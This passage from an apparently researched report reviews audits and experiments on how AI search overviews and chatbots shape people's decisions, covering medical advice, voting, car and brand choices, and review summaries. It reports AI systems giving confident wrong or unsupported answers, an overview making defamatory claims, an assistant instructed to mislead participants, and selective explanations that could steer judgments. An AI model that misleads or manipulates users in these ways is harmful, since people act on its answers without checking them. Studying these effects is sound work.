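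The third objection is stronger. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong when the test was being built, so overviews probably make fewer mistakes on everyday factual questions. But each SimpleQA question has one short answer, whereas someone choosing between treatments needs several facts and needs to know which ones matter. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well overviews help people choose.

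### Medical overviews and what they leave out

*Does the Citation Matter?* comes closer to measuring what a person making a decision needs. In September 2026, it sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote grading criteria for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points. For example, an answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews. On a sample of answers that physicians had also graded, it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another.

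The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and incorrect statements for the other 11%.

Some of the errors were serious, though. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named in advance a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% contained such a claim. On a more general test for any factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. Yet among those that passed and for which physicians had also named a specific claim to avoid, 28% contained that claim. Someone who checks only whether anything in an overview looks wrong could easily miss errors like these.

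Overviews referred the person to care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of the 413 questions that called for urgent care.

The completeness score is harder to interpret. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot answers, so some of the gap comes from the format. The questions were also longer than typical searches, although the main conclusions held when the researchers kept only the shorter ones. Still, a patient who reads only the overview doesn't learn about a warning sign it leaves out.

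About 9% of the overviews cited no source. The share was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk and 6.4% for those they classed as low-risk.

### False, unsupported or incomplete

Press reports and company posts often fail to distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. Webb calls every unsupported claim a "hallucination" and concludes that a third of claims are hallucinated, which sounds as if a third were made up. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews* quotes the more careful wording of *The New York Times*, which called accurate answers "ungrounded" if the linked websites did not completely support them.

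The Decoder describes two errors that differ in how easily a reader could catch them by opening the cited sources. One overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member. Opening the link would have exposed the mistake. Another overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another. A reader who opened only one of these sources could have become more confident in the wrong year.

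In the medical audit, how well an overview's links supported its statements was almost completely unrelated to its accuracy, as scored on the physicians' criteria. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training, or may find links after composing the answer, but they can't tell which from their data. Either way, a high share of supported statements is not good evidence that a medical overview is accurate, let alone complete.

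Support rates from different audits aren't comparable either.

| Audit | Searches | What the auditors compared claims with | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending topics | Full text of all cited pages | 89% |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | The specific passages that links point to | 67% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Detailed health questions | Pages cited for that statement | 57% |

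Oumi counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the cited page, while Xu and colleagues counted it as supported. The medical audit used an earlier version of Oumi's model, which was stricter than human judges. The model found support for 47% of the cited statements it could check, and the researchers corrected for its errors to get the 57% estimate. The plausible range for that estimate is 45% to 69%.

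The share of overviews that are fully supported is even more misleading, because it depends heavily on length. An overview with more claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had about 13 claims each, and Oumi's had about three. The fully supported share was 42% for Xu and colleagues and 43% among Oumi's correct answers, although Xu and colleagues found a much higher share of supported claims.

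### Voting information

Election rules differ between US states and change over time, so a chatbot that accurately repeats an official page can still give a voter last year's deadline. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the US group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports substantial differences in accuracy between services, and significant gaps between answers to questions in English and in Spanish. A voter could therefore learn little about the service they use from a single error rate for "AI".

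*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. A voter who gets an old registration deadline may miss the real one, while a voter who isn't told about one of several ways to vote may be fine unless it was the only one they could use.

The States United Democracy Center, a US non-profit organisation, also found incomplete answers when it tested ChatGPT and Google's AI. The services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A prominent link to that site could make up for many omissions in answers about voting, because the site has the full and current rules, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner has no equivalent source.

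### Compared with what?

The Decoder points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers without the overviews. That comparison matters more for decisions than the 9% error rate alone, because people also pick up false information from ordinary web pages.

In a made-up example, 1,000 people look up the same fact. With an overview, they all accept its answer, which is wrong 9% of the time. With only a list of links, some people read the wrong page and others give up.

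| Out of 1,000 people | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview | 910 | 90 | 0 |
| With links only | 800 | 60 | 140 |

The overview misleads 30 more people but leaves 110 more with the right answer. With these numbers, it is better overall unless a wrong answer is more than about 4.7 times as bad as no answer. It would be better for settling an argument about a film, but perhaps not for checking a drug dose, because someone without an answer might ask a pharmacist.

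Measuring how overviews affect the accuracy of people's answers would require experiments that give people the same questions with and without overviews and then grade their answers. Audits have instead compared the sources in overviews with those in ordinary search results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But half of those first-page links led to sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. When the researchers counted only the top three results for each search, the ordinary results scored slightly higher, at 0.75 against 0.74. People who open only the first few links would therefore not get more credible sources from the overview.

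The medical audit compared the pages cited in overviews with the top five ordinary search results and found the cited pages slightly weaker on four of six quality measures. Government and academic health sites appeared more often in the ordinary results, while overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often. The quality of the cited pages had very little to do with how well the overviews scored on accuracy and completeness, so these comparisons can't show which kind of search misleads people more.

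A German court did consider what ordinary search results would have shown. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ruled on a complaint against Google by a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for the publisher's name along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "Yes". It included claims that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, and it linked the publisher to unrelated companies.

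None of the cited pages linked the publisher to the companies. The first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The court thought this page would hardly have appeared if Google had shown only search results, and certainly not in first place. The missing support didn't by itself establish that the claim was false, but the publisher also submitted a sworn statement that it had no ties to the companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

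The court decided that the overview was Google's own statement, so Google was directly liable. For ordinary search results, German courts had required search engines to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), a commentary on the ruling, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should. The court replied that whoever makes a statement can still be liable for it even if readers could disprove it. It compared people who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

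The decision is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

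## Experiments on choices that have a right answer

Several experiments, unlike the audits, have compared the choices of people with and without a model's help. They used questions with one right answer, which are somewhat artificial but leave little doubt about who chose correctly.

### Two cars and one wrong number

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the US to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to compare five pairs of SUVs. The right choice in each pair was the SUV with more cargo space for its length, measured with the seats folded down, because a good delivery car holds many parcels and fits into small parking spaces. One group used a search engine built on Bing, which returned links. The other group, 51 people, used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which wrote out an answer with its calculations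 but gave no sources.

The experiment took place in spring 2023, when GPT-3.5 was the best OpenAI model researchers could build such a tool on. GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date.

The first four pairs were popular models that the tool usually got right. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier car look smaller.

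| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, four easy pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |

People with the tool took about half as long as people with the search engine. They did slightly better on the easy pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the 4Runner pair, only half as many people with the tool chose correctly as people with the search engine.

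None of the 27 people who got a wrong answer from the tool caught the mistake, and all of them chose the wrong car. The 47% who chose the right car were the 24 people who got a correct answer.

Whether people got a right answer depended on how they asked. Of the 30 who sent a single query, 23 got a wrong answer, most of them after pasting in the whole question. Most of the seven who got a right answer had put the question in their own words. Six of the ten people who sent two queries got a right answer. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate answers, probably because they asked for one measurement at a time. They did better because the model answered simpler questions correctly, not because they checked its answers. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about a car or a measurement again, although everyone could send up to ten queries per pair.

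With only 27 people, the true detection rate could be as high as about one in ten, which would still be low for a mistake that a second query could have exposed.

Participants also didn't notice anything wrong. Both groups gave the reliability of their results similarly high ratings. People with the tool rated the overall experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for people with the search engine.

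The 47% is a poor guide to how often people go wrong with such tools, because the researchers picked this pair because it tended to make the model fail. The more important finding is that people's choices followed the answer they got, whether it was right or wrong. A more accurate model would give fewer people a wrong answer but wouldn't necessarily make them better at spotting one.

The set-up discouraged checking, however. The tool gave no links to open, and participants received $4 regardless of accuracy. Spatharioti and colleagues also can't rule out that some people thought their job was to report what the tool said. In a follow-up experiment, more people asked again when the tool highlighted doubtful numbers in colour.

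### How often a tool can be wrong and still help

These results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool has to be before people do better with it than with search. Suppose that people choose correctly 95.3% of the time when the tool is right, and always choose wrongly when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong on a share e of questions, their overall accuracy is 0.953 × (1 − e). It matches the 92.3% that people reached with search when

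e = 1 − 0.923 / 0.953 ≈ 0.03

On these numbers, the tool stops improving people's choices if it gets more than about 3% of questions wrong. Oumi found wrong answers in 9% of Google's overviews, but that test used unusually hard questions, on which people using ordinary search would also have scored below 92.3%.

The estimate depends on a three-point difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for accuracy on the easy pairs is 83% to 97% with search and 89% to 98% with the tool. If the true figures were 83% and 98%, the tool could be wrong 15% of the time and people would still do as well with it as with search. If they were 97% and 89%, people would do worse with the tool even if it never made a mistake. The calculation also assumes that people with search do as well on the questions the tool gets wrong as on the others. They did for the 4Runner, but both groups could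 get a question wrong if the web itself is misleading.

It also leaves out the time people save. If an hour is worth $20 to someone, saving 1.8 minutes is worth 60 cents. When a wrong choice costs $200, including this saving raises the break-even error rate only from 3.1% to 3.5%. When a wrong choice costs $10, the rate rises to about 9%. So a tool that makes people's choices slightly worse may still be worth using for small purchases.

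The break-even rate can be much higher when people do badly without help. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people in the US and UK answered questions about videos on three topics: the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. The others also had a chat assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the videos. Everyone could answer without watching anything.

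The experiment had three rounds of three questions each. For some people, the assistant answered accurately in the first two rounds, then followed instructions to give confident, plausible but wrong answers in the third. The questions were about single facts, such as which gallery the thieves broke into, so the experiment tested whether people accept a false statement, not how they choose between options.

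People with an assistant finished about 10% faster on videos under a minute long and about 25% faster on videos one to five minutes long. When the assistant gave wrong answers, people who had watched the relevant part of the video were 5 to 9 points less accurate than the group without an assistant, and people who hadn't watched it were 29 to 32 points less accurate. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

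These comparisons understate the harm because each includes only people who watched the video or only people who didn't. People chose whether to watch, and those with an assistant watched much less, so the comparisons leave out the harm done by skipping the video. Including everyone's answers is fairer because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. For the longer videos, the published figures give roughly these results.

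| | Watched the relevant part | Accuracy if watched | Accuracy if not watched | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 72% | 86% | 50% | 76% |
| Accurate assistant | 38% | 93% | 85% | 88% |
| Misleading assistant | 36% | 81% | 17% | 40% |

The accurate assistant raised overall accuracy by about 12 points, and the misleading one lowered it by about 35.

The accurate assistant was right about 90% of the time and the misleading one about 10%. If people's accuracy falls in a straight line between these two points, an assistant could be wrong on about 30% of questions and still leave people no worse off than with the videos alone. The equivalent figure in the car experiment was 3%. Much of this difference comes from how well people did without an assistant. People comparing cars with a search engine were nearly always right, while people with only the videos often answered without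 having seen the relevant part.

The straight line is a guess, though, because an assistant that made many mistakes from the start might have lost people's trust in the first round. The assistant in this experiment made most of its mistakes only after two rounds in which people learned to depend on it. Among people whose assistant stayed accurate, the share of answers on long videos that came from the assistant alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third.

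Unlike in the car experiment, some people do seem to have become suspicious. In the last round, people asked the misleading assistant and then watched the relevant part for 16% of answers on short videos, compared with 8% for the accurate assistant. For long videos, the shares were 14% and 10%. People with the misleading assistant also saved less time in that round. They saved 24% on long videos, compared with 37% for people with the accurate one, and none on short videos. Checking was easier for them than for the car buyers, but most still didn't do it, even though the source was on the same screen and took at most a few minutes to watch.

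### Right answers that people don't take up

People can also fail to benefit from a model that can produce the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home. Participants had to choose a course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

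Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, which did very well at naming conditions. People using the same models did not.

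| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model during conversations with people | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| People in their final answers | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which means a little under half of them named one. They were also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a warning sign.

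The chatbots made no significant difference to how often people chose the right course of action. Only about 43% did, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. On their own, the models were right 56.3% of the time on average, so their advice was less reliable on this question.

The table shows that people lost information at two points. First, they didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors learn to ask such questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

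Second, people often didn't pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot made one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. That is hardly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

Unlike the car buyers, who received one answer and followed it, a person with a headache who reads two or three possible explanations has to choose between them. That takes some of the knowledge the person came to the chatbot for. An overview that lists several treatments or laptops creates the same problem if it doesn't help readers tell which one fits their situation.

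The chatbots caused some of the failures. Two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Chatbot advice correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. A few people managed to redirect the conversation after a mistake.

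The gap between models and people is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and people listed few conditions. The participants also weren't ill. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because both groups were people answering the same questions under the same scoring rule.

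Newer models may do better, but more medical knowledge alone would not be enough, because the models tested could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case when given all the details. A model that asked better questions, or explained which condition fitted best and why, might help more.

Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different cases than real people did. Experiments with real users are still uncommon in this area. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, most of the evidence on chatbots for symptoms and self-care comes from people's reports of their own views and use.

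People with medical training may make better use of a language model's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Their training presumably helped them judge which details to give the model and which suggestions to take seriously.

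### Whether reasons work better than a verdict

Two experiments tested whether giving people reasons for an AI's prediction improves their decisions, a natural remedy if people follow bare answers uncritically and choose poorly from bare suggestions. Participants judged cases with the prediction either alone or with a written analysis. Adding the analysis did not by itself improve decisions in either experiment.

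In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave people two tasks. In one, people read a short profile and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional prediction program recommended answers, which were right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a few sentences on how each feature of the profile, such as education or age, might have contributed to the recommendation.

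Some of the 284 participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw GPT-4's comments on the features, either all at once or one at a time in random order. Neither way of presenting the comments significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Each group had only 40 to 61 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The GPT-4 prompt may have contributed to the problem. It included an instruction to explain how the features supported the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right, and a statement that the study aimed to increase trust in AI advice. GPT-4 also wrote some comments that went against the recommendation, but people had to find them among seven or eight comments.

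Li and colleagues then built an algorithm to choose which comments each person should see. It works in three steps.

1. It predicts what the person would decide without help, and combines this with the program's recommendation into a target decision. Such a combination is often more accurate than either the person or the program alone.
2. Using data on how earlier participants reacted to different comments, it estimates which comment would do most to move the person towards the target, and shows that one.
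3. It repeats this until no remaining comment is likely to help.

In a new experiment with 844 people, those who saw the selected comments followed fewer wrong recommendations in both tasks. In the income task, they were also significantly more accurate than people who saw the recommendation alone. In the reoffending task, they were more accurate than people who saw the comments in other ways, but Li and colleagues report no significant gain over the recommendation alone.

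People with the algorithm saw about three comments per case on income, compared with about five for people who saw them in random order. Their better results depended more on which comments they saw than on how many, since the advantage remained when both groups saw the same number. Of the selected comments, 51% supported the recommendation on income when it was right, compared with 21% when it was wrong. The algorithm helped people reject bad recommendations by showing them mostly evidence against them.

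If a system can detect that its recommendation is probably wrong, it could recommend something else. Li and colleagues didn't test whether showing people the target decision directly would have worked as well as showing them selected reasons. Selected reasons might still be preferable because they leave people more room to disagree, but that benefit is separate from accuracy.

The same method could also push people towards a worse decision. The algorithm could lead someone to accept a prediction that a person has a high income by showing that the person is male, has a professional job and works in the private sector. It could lead someone to doubt that prediction by showing that the same person is fairly young, divorced and has little education. Li and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could select facts this way to make judges harsher towards particular groups. A shop could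 similarly choose which true facts about a laptop to put in its overview.

A flowing explanation may work better than separate comments on each feature. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the explanations. The 320 participants judged either people's incomes or whether secondary school students would pass a course. They saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

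The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever their style. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation with its prediction than when it gave the prediction alone. This should have helped them, since the AI was right more often than not, but much of the increase came from cases in which it was wrong. People were better at telling which predictions to reject when they saw no explanation. The researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

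More persuasive writing neither made people follow the AI even more nor reduced accuracy, though Marusich and colleagues had expected both. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. People may have found the exaggerated style unconvincing.

Both experiments involved predictions that people couldn't verify, even by reading carefully, such as whether a particular student had passed. The text mostly interpreted facts that people could already see in the profile on the screen. Fok and Weld argue that we shouldn't expect an explanation to improve people's decisions if it doesn't help them verify an answer. An overview of laptops is different if it supplies facts that the reader didn't have and can look up. These results therefore apply more to the paragraph in which an assistant argues for its top pick than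 to the specifications in a comparison table.

Another option is to explain the AI's doubts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier findings on explanations and reliance conflict, and compares explanations that argue for a verdict with explanations of why the model is uncertain about it. For example, someone choosing a laptop might learn more from reading that reviewers disagree about its battery than from another reason to buy it.

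### Asking a chatbot or looking at the data

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard as ways to explore data on machines in a simulated factory. The participants were 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Some used the dashboard, which had charts and filters, while others asked questions of the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o and retrieved the same data.

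Everyone did three tasks in the same order, from easy to hard. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The later tasks required people to find more information and combine it in more steps. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100%, with partial credit.

| Task | Score, chatbot | Score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
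| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Averaged over all three tasks, neither scores nor times differed reliably between the two groups. The chatbot was clearly faster on the easy task but not on the others. Its score advantage over the dashboard also fell by about 11 points from the easy task to the hard one, a statistically reliable change. The evidence that the chatbot improved scores on the easy task is weaker. The main analysis suggests a gain of 2 to 13 points, but Figliè and colleagues also report no significant difference on any single task in a supplementary analysis. The dashboard's small lead on the hard task could easily be due to chance.

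A plausible reason for the pattern is that a chatbot gives its answers one after another. This works for someone who needs a single number, but someone who needs to combine six has to remember the earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard keeps them in view. Similarly, a chat answer should work well for a shopper who wants to know the weight of one vacuum cleaner, but a table would probably be better for comparing five models on price, noise and suction.

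The dashboard took longer to learn and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so people using it may instead have caught up because they had practised by the time they reached the harder tasks. To separate the effects of practice and difficulty, the researchers would have had to give some people a harder task first, which they avoided because the later tasks built on the earlier ones.

The managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding than the dashboard on all three tasks, although the difference more than halved between the easy task and the hard one. On the hard task, they scored no better with the chatbot. They were no more willing to act on its answers alone than on what they saw on the dashboard, but they said they would be more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard after verifying the information with another analytical tool.

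## Experiments on how overviews shift preferences

An overview can also influence choices that have no right answer. Whether a town should add fluoride to its water, or which headphones are worth the money, depends partly on how much weight a person gives each consideration, and an overview can change those weights without containing a false statement. Researchers can't mark such choices right or wrong, so most measure whether people's opinions and choices change, which is easier than judging whether the change is an improvement.

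### One side of a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues tested whether a one-sided overview sways people who can also see the other side. They are a different team from the one that audited Google's overviews. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

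For about four in five people, the page also had an AI overview of roughly 100 words, at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote it from the headlines and snippets on the page, under instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The overview therefore contained only information that people could also read in the results.

Afterwards, people rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses before the experiment, which makes it harder to select favorable results later.

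| Shift towards the overview's side, on six-point scales | Benefit overview, compared with none | Harm overview, compared with none | Gap between the two groups of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Intention to use | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that overviews shifted all three outcomes. But they tested benefit and harm overviews jointly, and a joint test can be significant when only one kind has an effect. On their own, benefit overviews clearly shifted only attitudes. The two kinds did not differ significantly in the strength of their effect on any outcome, so these results don't show that harm overviews are more persuasive than benefit overviews.

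The last column is the most informative because both groups were given the same twelve results. The gap in attitudes is modest. If one reader were drawn at random from each group, the reader of the benefit overview would have the more favourable attitude about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the overviews had no effect. That is a small influence on a single shopper, but a search engine that showed the same slant to millions of people could change many decisions.

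Overviews at the top of the page shifted attitudes by roughly half a point, and overviews in the middle shifted them by about 0.3 points. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy support. Moving an overview down the page would probably weaken its influence without removing it.

Benefit overviews had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic and on people who trusted AI more. However, people rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the overview may have influenced those ratings too.

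Real overviews often mention both sides, so they should usually move people less than the ones tested here. On the other hand, the researchers asked everyone to browse the page, whereas a person at home might stop after the overview. Participants couldn't click on results. None of them read a human-written summary, so the effect may come from summaries in general. Some of the pages contained false claims, which the researchers corrected at the end. The false claims can't explain the results, because people without an overview saw them too.

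According to *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who used a chatbot with a partisan bias became more likely to adopt its opinions and make decisions that matched them, even when the bias was against their own party. People who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected.

### Reviews that change tone

In both of those experiments, researchers introduced the slant on purpose. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone of a text without being asked to. Six models summarised individual Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative.

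The two labels differed in an average of 26.42% of cases across product reviews and news interviews. Based on the figures for each model, the rate was about 22% for product reviews and 30% for news interviews. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, gives the average as 26.5%.

The researchers also asked 70 people to read either original reviews or generated summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62% (84 / 52 − 1). The paper and the announcement both misstate it as people being "32% more likely" to buy.

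Either number is easy to misread as the effect of summaries in general. For this experiment, the researchers picked examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, breaks down the changes for four of the models. Summaries turned a negative review into a positive one in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. Adding up all the changes in each direction gives this picture for product reviews:

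| Model | Summary more favourable than the review | Summary less favourable than the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Overall, these models didn't make products sound better. The most common change was from positive to neutral, though that may only be because so many of the reviews were positive to begin with. If 2% of summaries turn a bad review into a good one, and each of those raises the share of people willing to buy by 32 points, the average across all products rises by only about 0.6 points. But the affected products are the ones with bad reviews, where buyers most need the warning.

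A summary can get a different label from the original review without misleading anyone. In one example from the earlier version, a customer praises a tablet's apps and looks, complains about its storage, and then says "I am returning the tablet." GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentioned the return, the poor storage and the customisation they liked, so a shopper could reasonably find it a fair account of the customer's final opinion. A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper made a related objection, that many texts mix praise and criticism but the method allows only one label for each.

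*Soft Deception by Design*, a slide presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, concludes instead that generated review summaries systematically make sentiment more positive, most of all where buyers face the greatest risk from poor information. Differences in the models and reviews may explain the disagreement. A shop's summary usually combines many reviews, whereas Alessa and colleagues had models summarise them one at a time.

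The six models tested are all small or old by current standards, but the newer ones were not more faithful. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B changed the tone of 27.8% and 26.5% of product reviews, compared with 14.5% to 16% for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models. The Qwen and Gemma summaries were also more likely to follow the beginning of a review at the expense of its middle, which matters when a review opens with praise and mentions faults later.

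The researchers tried 18 remedies, and none worked in every case. For example, when they made Llama-3-8B less likely to choose negative words, the share of summaries that changed a product review's tone fell from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share that drew heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

### The same five brands

An overview's tone can only affect how people see an option if the overview includes that option. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "generated set" for the short list a model returns. Shoppers normally build a consideration set partly from memory, as when someone who needs a drill thinks of two or three brands. When they ask a chatbot, the model supplies the brands. Shoppers then have no shelf or catalogue to compare the list with, and asking the same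 question again may produce a different list.

Malthouse and colleagues tested how much the lists vary by asking six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all without web search. Each model answered each question 40 times in separate sessions, producing 1,200 lists.

The researchers calculated the share of lists that include each brand and the brand's mean reciprocal rank, which also accounts for its position. For the second measure, they scored a brand 1 when it came first in a list, 1/2 when it came second, 1/3 when it came third, and 0 when it was missing, and averaged the scores over all the lists. A brand that always comes second scores 0.5, and so does one that comes first in half the lists and is missing from the rest, so it helps to look at both measures.

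For three of the five products, the brands listed hardly varied. All 240 lists of drills, which were limited to five brands each, contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi and differed only in order. The paper reports the same pattern for cat food and cruises, though it must be approximate for cruises, because Disney Cruise Line occasionally appeared as well.

No model recommended some well-known brands, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for jackets, and Philips and Braun for coffee makers. How well known a brand was had little to do with how prominently the models recommended it, except to some extent for cruises. The best predictor was how often people searched for the brand on Google, although that doesn't mean the searches caused the recommendations. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend expensive brands.

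A shopper who checks one chatbot's list by asking another would probably get the same five drills and might take the match as confirmation. But the lists may match because the models learned from similar text, and both lists could omit a cheaper brand that suits the shopper.

Describing the intended use helped to a limited extent. The researchers wrote 20 requests for each product, such as one from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school trips, "something practical, not trendy." They looked closely at two brands that the models had never named.

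| Share of lists that included the brand | Craftsman drills | L.L.Bean jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the product named | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's needs described | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Wording from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models clearly contained some information about both brands but seldom mentioned them in response to ordinary requests. Shoppers can't be expected to use a brand's own wording in a request when they haven't thought of the brand.

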